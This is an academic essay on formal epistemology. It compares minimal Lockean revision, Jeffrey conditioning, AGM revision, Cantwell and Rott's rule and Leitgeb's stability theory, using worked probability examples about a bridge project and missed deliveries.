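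If the agent already believed ψ, revising by it changes nothing, so her beliefs are closed afterwards exactly when they were closed before. The inequality is then no longer necessary for closure. Flaminio and colleagues give an example with λ = 0.7 and four worlds of probability 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15. The agent's beliefs are closed, and the strongest is that one of the first two worlds is actual. Revising by "one of the first three worlds is actual" leaves her beliefs unchanged, although the third world is far too improbable to satisfy the inequality.

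In a later short paper, Flaminio and colleagues keep the revised beliefs closed under logic by letting the agent refuse information. She starts with closed beliefs and counts ψ as credible if she already believes it or if it satisfies the inequality. She revises by ψ if it is credible and otherwise changes nothing. This version can violate Success, because she may not end up believing ψ, and it still violates Preservation.

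The test also gives a strange account of what is credible, because it measures how evenly a proposition's probability is spread over its worlds, which has little to do with whether anyone should believe it. The bridge agent would refuse to believe that a delivery was missed, which she thought as likely as not. Yet she would accept the conjunction that a delivery was missed and the bridge opens late, which had a probability of 0.11, because a proposition true in only one world always satisfies the inequality. This is a counterexample to the claim by Flaminio and colleagues that their operator obeys success monotonicity, the principle that if the agent would accept a proposition, she would also accept anything it entails.

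### Three responses to the same news

AGM's theory, named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, assumes that beliefs are closed from the start. If the agent's beliefs do not rule out ψ, she adds ψ, draws every conclusion that follows from her old beliefs and ψ together, and removes nothing. The bridge agent's strongest belief was φ, so it becomes "φ and ψ". The three methods compare as follows:

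| After the news that a delivery was missed | Conditioning | Minimal Lockean revision | AGM revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes ψ | yes | yes | yes |
| Believes φ | no | yes | yes |
| Believes "φ and ψ" | no | no | yes |
| Beliefs closed | yes | no | yes |
| Number of beliefs, out of 16 propositions | 4 | 6 | 8 |

Each set of beliefs contains the one to its left. The AGM agent believes two propositions that the threshold agent does not: "φ and ψ", to which R gives 0.624, and "φ if and only if ψ", to which R gives 0.632. Closing the threshold agent's beliefs under logic would produce the AGM set.

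No Jeffrey shift by ψ justifies the AGM set at a threshold of 0.8, since the probability of the conjunction never gets above 0.78. So if the bridge agent keeps her conditional probabilities, she has to give up either φ or closure.

Minimal revision sometimes gives up closure even when the agent could maintain it and keep all her earlier beliefs. Let λ be 0.6, and let the worlds "φ and ψ", "φ and not-ψ", "ψ and not-φ" and "neither" have probabilities 0.42, 0.41, 0.10 and 0.07. The agent's logically strongest belief is φ, at 0.83, and she does not believe ψ, at 0.52. Conditioning on ψ raises "φ and ψ" to about 0.81, so she keeps φ, adds the conjunction and has exactly the beliefs that AGM recommends. Under minimal Lockean revision she also keeps φ, but the conjunction reaches only 0.48, so her beliefs are no longer closed because she believes φ and ψ separately but not together.

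### The six postulates

AGM's basic postulates for revising by ψ are conditions on the old and new beliefs and do not mention probabilities. Flaminio and colleagues check each of them for minimal Lockean revision:

| Postulate | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | The new beliefs contain everything that follows from them. | can fail |
| Success | The agent believes ψ. | holds |
| Inclusion | Every new belief follows from her old beliefs together with ψ. | holds |
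| Preservation | If her old beliefs do not rule out ψ, she keeps them all. | can fail |
| Consistency | If ψ is consistent, so are her new beliefs. | can fail |
| Extensionality | Logically equivalent information has the same effect. | holds |

Shear and Fitelson found that a threshold agent who conditions satisfies the same three postulates and can violate the same three. The postulates alone therefore give no reason to prefer either rule.

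**Success** holds because the revision sets R(ψ) to at least λ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Success the most controversial of the six postulates, since an agent might reasonably find some claims too implausible to accept. Minimal Lockean revision never lets the agent reject a claim for this reason, and it raises a proposition's probability to 0.8 whether that probability was 0.001 or 0.7 beforehand.

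**Extensionality** needs no work. R depends only on the worlds where ψ is true, and logically equivalent propositions are true in the same worlds.

**Inclusion** follows from the earlier comparison with conditioning, but it also has a short direct proof. The revision never lowers the probability of a ψ-world, so "ψ and not-φ" does not become less probable. Its negation, "if ψ, then φ", therefore does not become more probable. This conditional is true wherever φ is true, so

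R(φ) ≤ R(if ψ, then φ) ≤ P(if ψ, then φ).

If she believes φ after the revision, the first number is at least λ, so the last is too. This means she already believed the conditional, which together with ψ entails φ. In the bridge example, the three numbers are 0.816, 0.824 and 0.89.

The proof works for any Jeffrey shift that does not lower the probability of ψ. Genin's 2017 talk, *How Inductive is Bayesian Conditioning?*, reports Fitelson's conjecture that Jeffrey's rule would violate Inclusion. Genin refuted the conjecture, and a 2017 note with the same title contains the proof.

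Inclusion can fail if the shift lowers the probability of ψ. Suppose ψ has probability 0.95, and φ has probability 0.75 given ψ and is true whenever ψ is false. The conditional "if ψ, then φ" then has probability 0.7625. Jeffrey's rule with α = 0.8 would lower the probability of ψ to 0.8 and raise that of φ to 0.8, so an agent told ψ would come to believe something that did not follow from ψ and her old beliefs. Minimal Lockean revision avoids this because it changes nothing when she already believes ψ.

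Genin's note also extends Shear and Fitelson's result about the golden threshold of about 0.618. Suppose an agent with this threshold does not believe φ after a Jeffrey shift. If her old probability for ψ was less than 0.618 times her new one, she already believed "if ψ, then not-φ". When beliefs are closed under logic, minimal Lockean revision protects them as conditioning does, without this requirement on ψ's probability, because it keeps every belief that conditioning keeps.

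Inclusion also has critics. Gerhard Schurz, whom Genin quotes, objects that AGM expansion is "not at all creative but merely additive", whereas people form general hypotheses after seeing enough instances. If an agent who satisfies Inclusion sees fifty black ravens and comes to believe that all ravens are black, she must already have believed that if the first fifty are black, all ravens are. Genin regards this requirement as deeply anti-inductive.

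The objection is weaker than it seems for a threshold agent. In the raven example, the agent gave this conditional a probability of 0.99 mostly because she doubted that the first fifty would all be black, so she need not have considered it a law she could rely on. Shear and Fitelson add that new information can also undermine old beliefs, which deduction from those beliefs never does.

**Closure** fails whenever she keeps a belief that does not follow from a newly accepted ψ. It can also fail when she already believed ψ, because the revision then does not repair any earlier failure of closure.

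**Consistency** fails in Flaminio and colleagues' example, a lottery with four equally probable worlds and λ = 0.75. Revising by something the agent already believes changes nothing, so the beliefs remain inconsistent, as in the five-ticket case.

Minimal revision can produce inconsistent beliefs even when the old beliefs were consistent. Suppose an agent with a threshold of 0.8 is 90 per cent sure that none of the bridge's four suppliers has missed a delivery. She gives each supplier a probability of 0.025 of being the only one that did, and rules out that more than one did. Her strongest belief is that nobody missed a delivery, and her beliefs are closed under logic. She then revises by "someone missed a delivery". The probability for each supplier rises to 0.2, and the probability that nobody missed a delivery falls to 0.2. She now believes that someone missed a delivery, but also believes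 of each supplier, with probability exactly 0.8, that it did not.

Conditioning avoids the problem here because each supplier's probability of being the culprit rises to 0.25, so she suspends judgement about all of them. With five equally likely suppliers, each probability would rise only to 0.2, and conditioning would produce the same inconsistency.

**Preservation** fails too, as in the case with λ = 7/8 where the agent gave up φ. It also conflicts with Closure under minimal revision. Suppose the agent newly comes to believe ψ, which her old beliefs do not rule out, and φ is an old belief that does not follow from ψ. If she keeps φ, Closure fails because she does not believe φ ∧ ψ, and if she drops φ, Preservation fails. So she can satisfy both only if all her old beliefs follow from ψ.

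Conditioning faces no such general conflict, as the example with λ = 0.6 showed. Shear and Fitelson conclude that an agent who conditions satisfies all six postulates if her old beliefs are closed and consistent and λ is at most 0.618. This is not quite right, because with a threshold of 0.6 and three equally likely suppliers, conditioning on "someone missed a delivery" gives each supplier a 1/3 chance of being the culprit and makes the agent's beliefs inconsistent. Genin's version in *Full & Partial Belief* avoids this by requiring the new beliefs to be closed and consistent as well.

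### Should beliefs be closed?

Defenders of closure often appeal to Isaac Levi, who treats a belief set as everything an agent is committed to believing, whether or not she has worked it out. This answers the complaint that closure demands superhuman reasoning, but it does not explain why the bridge agent believes φ and believes ψ but does not believe their conjunction. She has already worked out that the conjunction has a probability of 0.624. The dispute is about whether her two beliefs commit her to believing the conjunction.

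The practical argument for closure is more persuasive. People use beliefs as premises to avoid recalculating probabilities at every step. If the bridge agent can rely on each of two beliefs but not on both together, she has to go back to her probabilities whenever a plan depends on both, so her all-or-nothing beliefs save her little effort.

But closure would save effort by letting the agent ignore the risk that accumulates when she combines beliefs. Suppose the contractor avoids a penalty only if the bridge opens on time and a missed delivery explains the extra costs. A plan that depends on both has a 38 per cent chance of failing, almost twice the risk she accepts in a single belief. The risk grows with more premises, until she relies on a conclusion that is almost certainly false, as in the lottery.

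Shear and Fitelson make a similar point with a scoring rule from Dorst. A true belief eards some credit, and a false one incurs a larger penalty. The agent maximises her total expected score by believing the propositions whose probability reaches a threshold, which is fixed by the ratio of penalty to credit. If the credit is 1 and the penalty is 4, the threshold is 0.8. For the bridge agent under R, believing "φ and ψ" then has an expected score of 0.624 − 4 · 0.376 = −0.88. Under AGM revision, she would have to believe it anyway to keep her beliefs closed under logic. The calculation assumes that the value of a set of beliefs is the sum of the values of its members, and someone who thinks that beliefs are useful because they fit together will reject that assumption.

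Jonathan Cohen's distinction between belief and acceptance, which Genin discusses, might satisfy both sides. To believe something is to be disposed to feel that it is true, and to accept it is to adopt a policy of using it as a premise. Cohen requires closure only for acceptance, so the bridge agent could believe φ and ψ separately, and accept both as premises only where she is willing to accept their conjunction. Genin warns that heavy use of the distinction threatens the unity of a person's mental life. The distinction would also leave the threshold agent with the original difficulty of deciding when a belief is safe enough to accept.

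I think the argument from risk is the stronger one for an agent who has probabilities and can consult them, but it does not justify every gap that minimal revision creates. If the agent with a threshold of 0.6 had conditioned, she could have believed the conjunction, with probability 0.81. She lacked that belief only because she raised the probability of ψ no further than she had to.

### Should old beliefs survive consistent news?

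Preservation is attractive for an agent who has only all-or-nothing beliefs. If ψ is consistent with everything she believes, her beliefs give her no basis for choosing which to drop. Once she has probabilities, she can see that ψ is evidence against some of her beliefs, and she needs a justification for ignoring this evidence.

Genin's talk has a more extreme version of the Ford example. Emily is in Berlin with probability 0.8, in Amsterdam with probability 0.11 and in New York with probability 0.09. With a threshold of 0.9, an agent believes that Emily is in Europe. She then learns that Emily is not in Berlin. AGM revision keeps the belief about Europe, so the agent comes to believe that Emily is in Amsterdam. But Amsterdam is only slightly more probable than New York, so it is hard to see what would entitle her to that belief. Conditioning puts Amsterdam, and therefore Europe, at 0.55,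 while minimal Lockean revision lowers "Europe" from 0.91 to about 0.6. Both methods therefore give up the belief that Emily is in Europe.

*Belief Revision from Probability* describes a case where Preservation has an even worse result. Someone will flip a fair coin until it lands heads. With a threshold of 0.99, an agent can reasonably believe that it will land heads within seven flips, since the probability of this is about 0.992. Suppose the first six flips then land tails. This is consistent with the earlier belief, so Preservation requires the agent to keep that belief and, by closure, to believe that the seventh flip will land heads, which has a probability of only 1/2. Goodman and Salow, who wrote the paper, take such cases to show that Preservation is false, but they keep closure.

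## Can another rule for belief keep both old beliefs and closure?

At a threshold of 0.8, no Jeffrey shift lets the bridge agent keep φ, add ψ and believe their conjunction, because the conjunction's probability never rises above 0.78. This assumes that she believes every proposition whose probability reaches the threshold, and no others. Some theorists keep Jeffrey's rule but change that assumption. Cantwell and Rott still require every belief to reach the threshold, but add a condition that keeps beliefs closed under logic. Leitgeb ties belief to what he calls stability, which a proposition can have at a probability well below 0.8.

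### The most probable worlds up to the threshold

Cantwell and Rott's agent takes the most probable world first, then the next most probable, and continues until the total probability reaches λ. If several worlds are equally probable, she takes them all together. She believes whatever is true in every world she has taken. Her beliefs are therefore always consistent and closed under logical consequence, and each has a probability of at least λ. But she can fail to believe a proposition whose probability is at least λ. In the five-ticket lottery she takes all five worlds together, so she doesn't believe that any particular ticket will lose, and the same would be true with a million tickets.

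In the bridge example, the two most probable worlds are the φ-worlds, with probabilities 0.48 and 0.39. Their total is 0.87, so φ is her strongest belief, as it was under the Lockean rule.

To revise by ψ, she raises its probability to a value α high enough for her to believe it. The threshold itself may not be high enough. After the shift to 0.8, the four worlds have probabilities 0.624, 0.192, 0.176 and 0.008. The first two are again the φ-worlds, with a total of 0.816, so she believes φ and does not believe ψ. For her to believe ψ, "ψ and not-φ" has to become more probable than "φ and not-ψ":

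0.22α > 0.96(1 − α), which means that α is above about 0.814.

At that point the two ψ-worlds become the most probable, and ψ replaces φ as her strongest belief. A larger shift does not bring φ back, since the world where φ and ψ are both true would need a probability of 0.8 on its own. So she ends up with the same beliefs as if she had conditioned. There is also no smallest shift that makes her believe ψ, because at the exact value where the two worlds are equally probable, her strongest belief includes both and she does not yet believe ψ.

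Delgrande's *Revising Beliefs on the Basis of Evidence* uses almost the same rule for belief, but its agent conditions on an uncertain observation instead of choosing α. Suppose a colleague who is right four times out of five reports that a delivery was missed. The bridge agent's probability for ψ rises from 0.5 to 0.8, which gives her the four probabilities above, and she does not believe the report. Delgrande accepts that an agent who receives ψ may not come to believe it, but in his account she will at least not believe its negation.

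### Why old beliefs are lost at every shift

Preservation is the postulate that an agent keeps all her beliefs when the new information is consistent with them. It fails in a simple case. An engineer thinks that a faulty bolt came from supplier 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. With λ at 0.8, her strongest belief is that it came from 1 or 2. She then revises by "supplier 1 or 3".

If she kept her old belief, closure would require her to believe that the bolt came from supplier 1. But supplier 1 has only two thirds of the probability of "1 or 3", so its probability stays below 0.8 however large the shift is. At α = 0.8, the probabilities of suppliers 1, 2 and 3 are about 0.53, 0.20 and 0.27. Suppliers 1 and 3 are now the two most probable and together reach 0.8, so "1 or 3" is her strongest belief, as it is for every higher α.

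Cantwell and Rott prove that cases like this exist at every threshold. Two worlds get a probability of λ/2 each, and the remaining 1 − λ is spread over enough other worlds that each is less probable than either of those two. When the agent learns that one of the two is not the actual world, the other's probability given the news is less than λ. If she changes her probabilities by Jeffrey's rule, no rule that requires every belief to have a probability of at least λ can satisfy both closure and Preservation here.

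### Why the agent can jump to conclusions

Inclusion, the postulate that every new belief should follow from the old beliefs together with the new information, holds for Lockean beliefs under any shift that raises ψ. It can fail under Cantwell and Rott's rule. Suppose the engineer gives the first three of eleven suppliers probabilities of 0.40, 0.37 and 0.03, and each of the other eight 0.025. The first two total only 0.77, so she must also include the third, and her strongest belief is "1, 2 or 3".

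She now revises by "2 or 3". Supplier 2 has 92.5 per cent of that proposition's probability. While α is below about 0.865, supplier 2's probability is below 0.8 and the next most probable world is still supplier 1, so she does not yet believe "2 or 3". Once α reaches that value, supplier 2 alone reaches 0.8, so she goes straight to believing that the bolt came from supplier 2, although her old beliefs and the news together entail only "2 or 3".

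A Lockean agent with the same probabilities would believe the same thing about supplier 2, but she would already have believed that supplier 3 was not responsible, since that had a probability of 0.97. In general, φ can reach λ after such a shift only if "if ψ, then φ" had reached λ before the shift. A Lockean agent would therefore already have believed that conditional, but Cantwell and Rott's agent may not have, because high probability is necessary but not sufficient for her to believe something.

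Inclusion may not be at fault here. The engineer appears to jump to a conclusion only because she had refused to believe a claim that was 97 per cent probable. She refused because she needed supplier 3 to bring her total up to 0.8.

### Withdrawing a belief

Jeffrey's rule can also lower a probability, so Cantwell and Rott use it for giving up beliefs. To withdraw a belief, the agent lowers its probability until she no longer believes it. If she lowers it no further than necessary, she gains no new beliefs.

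AGM's theory links withdrawal and revision by three well-known principles, and all three can fail. Suppose an agent with a threshold of 0.8 considers when the bridge will open:

| The bridge opens | Prior | After withdrawing "on time or a week late" | After revising by "a year late or never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| on time | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.171 |
| a week late | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.029 |
| a year late | 0.015 | 0.12 | 0.600 |
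| never | 0.005 | 0.04 | 0.200 |

At first, her strongest belief is that the bridge will open on time. To withdraw "on time or a week late", she has to lower its probability from 0.98 to 0.84, the point at which "a year late" becomes as probable as "a week late". Her strongest belief is then that the bridge will open on time, a week late or a year late. If she instead revises by "a year late or never", she raises its probability to 0.8 and believes it and its consequences.

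Recovery is the principle that an agent who withdraws a belief and then adds it back should regain all her old beliefs. If this agent adds "on time or a week late" back to what she believes after the withdrawal, she regains only that belief, not her belief that the bridge will open on time. But her probabilities contain more information than her beliefs do. If she used Jeffrey's rule to raise the probability of "on time or a week late" back to 0.98, she would return to exactly her prior and so regain all her old beliefs.

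According to the Levi identity, revising by a proposition means withdrawing its negation and then adding the proposition. Here, doing this would leave her believing that the bridge will open a year late, whereas revising directly leaves her allowing that it may never open. "A year late" has only three quarters of the probability of "a year late or never", so no shift would raise it to 0.8.

The Harper identity goes in the other direction. To withdraw a belief, the agent keeps only the old beliefs that would also survive revision by the negation of the withdrawn belief. She would then believe "on time, a year late or never". This rules out a week's delay, which has a probability of 0.12 after the withdrawal, but leaves open that the bridge never opens, which has a probability of 0.04.

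Cantwell and Rott count these failures against the principles rather than against their theory. Their case against the two identities is strong, since an agent who followed either one here would believe something too improbable or rule out the wrong possibility. They can make much the same argument against Preservation in the three-supplier case. But their theory does not provide a rule that keeps both old beliefs and closure.

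### Stable sets

Leitgeb's proposal allows the bridge agent to keep both. A set of worlds S is stable if its probability is above 1/2 given any proposition that is consistent with it. The hardest test for S is a proposition that contains only one S-world, w, and every world outside S. Given this proposition, the probability of S is

P(w) / (P(w) + P(not-S)),

which is above 1/2 exactly when w is more probable than everything outside S taken together. So S is stable if every one of its worlds passes this test.

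The same requirement is part of the closure condition for Lockean beliefs. In 2026, Flaminio, Godo and colleagues proved in *Probabilistic Epistemic Spaces, Lockean Beliefs, Stable Beliefs and Change* that any stable set is the strongest belief of a Lockean agent whose threshold equals the set's probability. They also proved the converse, that the strongest belief of any closed Lockean belief set is stable. Stable sets always form a chain, with each contained in the next. The bridge agent has three stable sets: φ, "φ or ψ" and the logical truth.

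*Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (Mierzewski 2025) distinguishes two versions of the theory that Leitgeb has defended. Under the stability rule, the agent's strongest belief is the smallest stable set, while the Humean thesis allows it to be any stable set. If a higher bound r replaces 1/2, each world in S must be more than r/(1 − r) times as probable as everything outside S combined. With r = 0.8 the factor is 4, and the bridge agent no longer believes φ, since 0.39 is less than four times 0.13. Her strongest belief would be "φ or ψ".

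### Which shift matches AGM revision?

In *Belief Revision in a Probabilistic Setting*, Delgrande, Lakemeyer and colleagues use the stability rule with the bound at 1/2 to rank worlds by plausibility. The worlds in the smallest stable set come first. Next comes the smallest set of remaining worlds in which each member is more probable than all the remaining worlds outside the set together, and so on. An agent who revises by ψ then believes whatever holds in all the highest-ranked ψ-worlds. They prove that this form of revision satisfies all the AGM postulates.

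In the bridge agent's ranking, the two φ-worlds come first, then "ψ and not-φ", then "neither". The highest-ranked ψ-world is the one where φ is also true, so she should come to believe "φ and ψ".

This gives her new beliefs but not her new probabilities. Delgrande and colleagues therefore ask which Jeffrey shifts would produce the same beliefs. Let M be the set of highest-ranked ψ-worlds and w its least probable member. M is stable after a shift to α if w is then more probable than everything outside M:

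α · P(w)/P(ψ) > 1 − α · P(M)/P(ψ).

Rearranging gives a lower bound on α:

α > P(ψ) / (P(w) + P(M)).

In the bridge example, M contains only one world, whose prior probability is 0.39, so the bound is 0.5/0.78, or about 0.641. Any larger shift makes "φ and ψ" her strongest belief. At α = 0.8 she has the same probabilities as under minimal Lockean revision, but now she believes φ, ψ and their conjunction, and her beliefs are closed.

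She keeps both closure and her old beliefs because she requires a lower probability for belief. The conjunction still has a probability of 0.624, and she believes it because that is more than the 0.376 left for everything else. With a shift to 0.65, she would believe it at 0.507.

On Leitgeb's Humean thesis, this can be described as a change of threshold. Before the news, any threshold above 0.61 and up to 0.87 gives the bridge agent her beliefs. After the shift to 0.8, the threshold can be no higher than 0.624. An agent whose threshold started at 0.62 could leave it there, but one whose threshold started at 0.8 has to lower it to match AGM revision. Mierzewski doubts that such a change is rational unless one has independent reasons to accept the AGM postulates. It does seem odd for news of a missed delivery to lower her standard for belief.

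### When no shift works

The lower bound guarantees that M is stable, but α also needs an upper bound, because a smaller set might be stable too, and then the agent would believe more than AGM revision permits. In an example from Delgrande and colleagues, four worlds have probabilities 0.40, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.10, and the agent revises by a proposition true in worlds 1, 2 and 4. AGM revision gives "1 or 2" as her strongest belief. A Jeffrey shift produces this belief only if α is above 0.833 and at most 0.9375. If she shifts to 0.95, world 1 reaches 0.507 and is stable by itself, so she believes that world 1 is actual.

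Sometimes no shift satisfies both bounds. Flaminio and colleagues adapt an example from the earlier paper, in which worlds 1 to 4 have probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.05. The smallest stable set contains the first three. AGM revision by "1 or 2" makes "1 or 2" the agent's strongest belief. A Jeffrey shift that gives "1 or 2" probability α gives world 1 probability 2α/3 and world 2 probability α/3. "1 or 2" is then stable only if α/3 is greater than 1 − α, which means that α is above 0.75. But world 1 is stable alone if 2α/3 is above 1/2, which is also true whenever α is above 0.75. No shift therefore makes "1 or 2" the smallest stable set, so none matches AGM revision.

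Delgrande and colleagues prove that if α satisfies both bounds, all the AGM postulates hold, apart from an adjustment for contradictory information, which their agent ignores. If α satisfies only the lower bound, two postulates, Inclusion and Superexpansion, can fail. Superexpansion extends Inclusion to conjunctions. It requires that whatever the agent believes after revising by "ψ and χ" follow from χ together with what she would believe after revising by ψ alone. They suggest that these two postulates may be too strict for an agent with probabilities.

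A further difficulty arises when the agent already believes ψ. Flaminio and colleagues consider four worlds with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The agent's strongest belief is "1, 2 or 3", which has probability 0.9. If someone tells her that "1, 2 or 3" is true, the bounds allow any α above 9/11 and up to 0.9. Any α below 0.9 would make her less confident of what she has just been told.

Their repair changes nothing if she already believes ψ, and otherwise lets her end up with a smaller stable set than AGM revision prescribes. They prove that the values of α above the lower bound divide into finitely many intervals, each with its own strongest belief, which becomes more specific as α rises. For example, suppose five worlds have probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.05, and she revises by a proposition true in worlds 1, 2 and 5. Her strongest belief is "1 or 2" if α is above 0.75 and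 at most 0.9375, and world 1 if α is higher.

They then choose the midpoint of the first interval, about 0.844 in this example. For the original bridge agent, the interval runs from 0.641 to 1, so she would move her credence in ψ to about 0.82 and believe "φ and ψ" with credence 0.64. In the case where no shift matched AGM revision, the midpoint is 0.875, and the agent believes world 1 with credence of about 0.58.

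The new rule gives a result for any consistent ψ, and it never lowers the probability of information she did not already believe. (The lower bound is below P(ψ) only if M was stable beforehand, in which case she believed ψ.) But Inclusion and Superexpansion can fail. Flaminio and colleagues present the midpoint as a compromise between a small change and a high probability for the new beliefs. But the midpoint depends on which sets are stable, not on how good the evidence for ψ is, so it is as open to challenge as the choice of α = λ in minimal Lockean revision. It also no longer gives the smallest change that produces these beliefs, since any value nearer to the lower end would give a smaller one.

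### Stability with ordinary conditioning

An agent who uses stability to decide what to believe has less reason to avoid conditioning. Mierzewski studies an agent who conditions on whatever she learns and then applies the stability rule, and shows that this agent satisfies Preservation. To see why when the bound is 1/2, let S be the agent's smallest stable set before she learns ψ, and suppose that ψ is true in some of the worlds in S. Each of these worlds was more probable than all the worlds outside S combined, so it was also more probable than the part of ψ outside S. Conditioning on ψ preserves these comparisons, so the part of S where ψ is true is stable afterwards. Her new strongest belief is that part of S or something more specific, so she keeps all her old beliefs.

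When the bridge agent conditions on ψ, "φ and ψ" has probability 0.78 and "ψ and not-φ" has probability 0.22. Under the stability rule she believes "φ and ψ", so she keeps φ. Conditioning made her give up φ only because her threshold was 0.8. With the stability rule, she doesn't need to keep her probability for ψ below 1 to protect beliefs that are consistent with ψ.

Mierzewski also proves a stronger result, Rational Monotonicity. If the agent would believe φ after learning ψ, and would not then rule out χ, she would still believe φ after learning "ψ and χ".

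But the agent can violate Inclusion, and with it a principle about reasoning by cases. In Mierzewski's example, someone draws a ball from an urn with four red, three green and three blue balls. At first no colour or pair of colours is stable, so she has no beliefs about the colour. If she learns that the ball is not green, red has a probability of 4/7 and she believes that the ball is red, and hence not blue. If she learns that it is green, she also believes that it is not blue. She can foresee that she will believe "not blue" once she learns whether the ball is green, yet she does not believe it now.

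Mierzewski leaves it to readers to decide how irrational this is, but argues that we may have to accept it to keep Rational Monotonicity. Kevin Kelly and Hanti Lin proved that, under some plausible assumptions, no rule for deriving beliefs from probabilities lets an agent who conditions satisfy both that principle and reasoning by cases. Since AGM revision satisfies both, it cannot in general give the same beliefs as conditioning and then applying such a rule.

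Kelly and Lin prefer to keep reasoning by cases. Their agent rules out a world if another is more than q times as probable. If q is 4, the bridge agent starts out believing φ, because the most probable world has probability 0.48, more than four times the 0.11 of "ψ and not-φ". Conditioning on ψ eliminates that most probable world. The most probable remaining world is only about 3.5 times as probable as "ψ and not-φ", so she stops believing φ, though her beliefs are still closed.

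Mierzewski's main theorem characterises the patterns of revision that result from stability and conditioning. AGM revision needs only a plausibility ranking of worlds, but such a ranking cannot represent these patterns, because the theorem's conditions compare the combined probabilities of different sets of worlds. An agent who knew only her beliefs and such a ranking could not always work out how to revise.

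### How low a bar, and how fine a division?

The stability rule with a bound of 1/2 can make it very easy or very hard to believe something. In the earlier Emily example, an agent who conditions on Emily not being in Berlin gives Amsterdam a probability of 0.55. Since this is more than half, the agent believes that Emily is in Amsterdam. But when a fair coin is flipped until it lands heads, each possible number of flips is as probable as all higher numbers together. Only the set of all outcomes is then stable, so the agent does not even believe that heads will come up within a thousand flips. If the coin is very slightly biased towards heads, the agent believes that heads will come up on the first flip.

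As with closure for Lockean beliefs, the result depends on how finely the agent divides the possibilities. If the bridge agent starts to consider two unrelated coin tosses before she hears about the delivery, the less probable φ-world splits into four worlds of 0.0975 each. That is less than the 0.13 outside φ, so φ is no longer stable. Her strongest belief becomes "φ or ψ", and a third toss would leave her believing only logical truths.

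Cantwell and Rott's rule handles coin tosses, since dividing every world in the same proportions does not change the order in which the agent takes them. Uneven divisions can still make her lose a belief. Suppose she divides only the world where no delivery was missed and the bridge opens on time, according to which of ten equally likely guests cuts the ribbon. Each new world has a probability of 0.048 and so comes after "ψ and not-φ", which has 0.11. To reach 0.8 she has to take every world except "neither", so she no longer believes φ.

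*Belief Revision from Probability* avoids this by making belief relative to a question. Its theory works much like Cantwell and Rott's, except that the agent ranks the possible answers to her question instead of single worlds, and she conditions on new evidence. If she is asking only whether the bridge opens on time and whether a delivery was missed, the ten ribbon-cutting worlds count as a single answer with a probability of 0.48, and she believes φ again. But no choice of question lets her keep φ after she conditions on ψ, because the theory also requires every belief to reach the threshold, and φ then has a probability of only 0.78.

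## What happens when information keeps arriving?

So far, each revision of the bridge agent's beliefs has started from her original probabilities. When a second piece of news arrives, she has to revise probabilities she has already revised, and her final beliefs can depend on the order in which the two pieces arrive.

### Two reports in two orders

Let ψ again be "a delivery was missed", and let χ now be "the crew worked a full day". The agent thinks these seldom go together, because a missed delivery usually leaves the crew with nothing to do. Her threshold is 0.8. One colleague tells her ψ and another tells her χ, and she uses minimal Lockean revision each time:

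| World | Prior | After ψ | After ψ, then χ | After χ, then ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ψ and χ | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| ψ and not-χ | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.188 | 0.400 |
| χ and not-ψ | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.400 | 0.188 |
| neither | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| Probability of ψ | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.588 | 0.8 |
| Probability of χ | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.8 | 0.588 |

The first report lowers the probability of χ to 0.32. To raise it to 0.8, she then multiplies the probabilities of the χ-worlds by 2.5 and those of the other worlds by about 0.29. Most of ψ's probability was in worlds where χ is false, so the probability of ψ drops to 0.588 and she stops believing it. If the reports arrive in the reverse order, she stops believing χ instead.

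If she had conditioned on both reports, in either order, she would have ended up with her old probabilities given "ψ and χ", and so would have been certain of both.

Giving up ψ on hearing χ isn't unreasonable in itself, because she began by believing, with probability exactly 0.8, that just one of the two was true. But it is hard to defend a choice between them that depends on which colleague she happened to meet first.

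Even a weak negative correlation between ψ and χ can make her lose her belief in ψ. After the first revision, ψ has probability exactly λ. If she doesn't yet believe χ, revising by χ moves the probability of ψ towards its probability given χ, so ψ falls below the threshold if χ counts against it at all. Suppose the four worlds had started at 0.24, 0.26, 0.26 and 0.24, so that ψ and χ were almost independent. Revising by ψ and then χ would still leave ψ below the threshold, at 0.792.

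The problem remains if the colleagues repeat their reports in turn. In the original example, the probability of the report she heard less recently is 0.588 after two reports, then 0.738, 0.785 and 0.797 after the next three. It approaches 0.8 without reaching it, because these revisions never remove the negative correlation. So at every stage she believes whichever report came last and not the other. She would believe both if she took in the two reports together and made the smallest change in Kullback-Leibler divergence that brings each of them up to 0.8. Their conjunction would then have a probability of about 0.60. She loses a belief in the sequence because each revision is made without requiring the previous report to stay at 0.8.

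### Is this a defect of Jeffrey's rule?

Philosophers have long complained that the order of revisions matters under Jeffrey's rule. Weisberg's *Commutativity or Holism?* lists Hartry Field, Zoltan Domotor, Brian Skyrms, Bas van Fraassen and Frank Döring among those who raised the worry. In the simplest case, an agent who moves her probability for a single proposition ψ to 0.8 and then to 0.9 ends at 0.9, but if she takes the values in reverse order, she ends at 0.8.

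Lange (2000), in *Is Jeffrey Conditionalization Defective By Virtue of Being Non-Commutative?*, replied that reversing the order of the probability values does not reverse the order of the experiences that produced them. Weisberg illustrates this with a jelly bean in dim light. A first glance raises your probability that it is red from 0.1 to 0.8, and a second raises it to 0.9. In the reverse order, you would need a much clearer first glance to go from 0.1 to 0.9, and then a second glance that made the bean look less red than you had thought to drop to 0.8. These are different experiences, so there is no reason to expect the same result.

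In *Probability Kinematics and Commutativity* (2002), Carl Wagner argues that the concern was unjustified, because two agents learn the same thing when their Bayes factors are equal, not when their new probabilities are. The Bayes factor is the new odds on a proposition divided by the old odds. The first glance took the odds on red from 1/9 to 4, a factor of 36, and the second took them from 4 to 9, a factor of 2.25. If you apply 2.25 first, your probability goes from 0.1 to 0.2, and the factor of 36 then takes it to 0.9, where it ended before. The order also doesn't matter when the revisions concern different propositions, because each revision multiplies the probabilities of the worlds on one side by some number relative to those on the other, and these multiplications can be done in any order.

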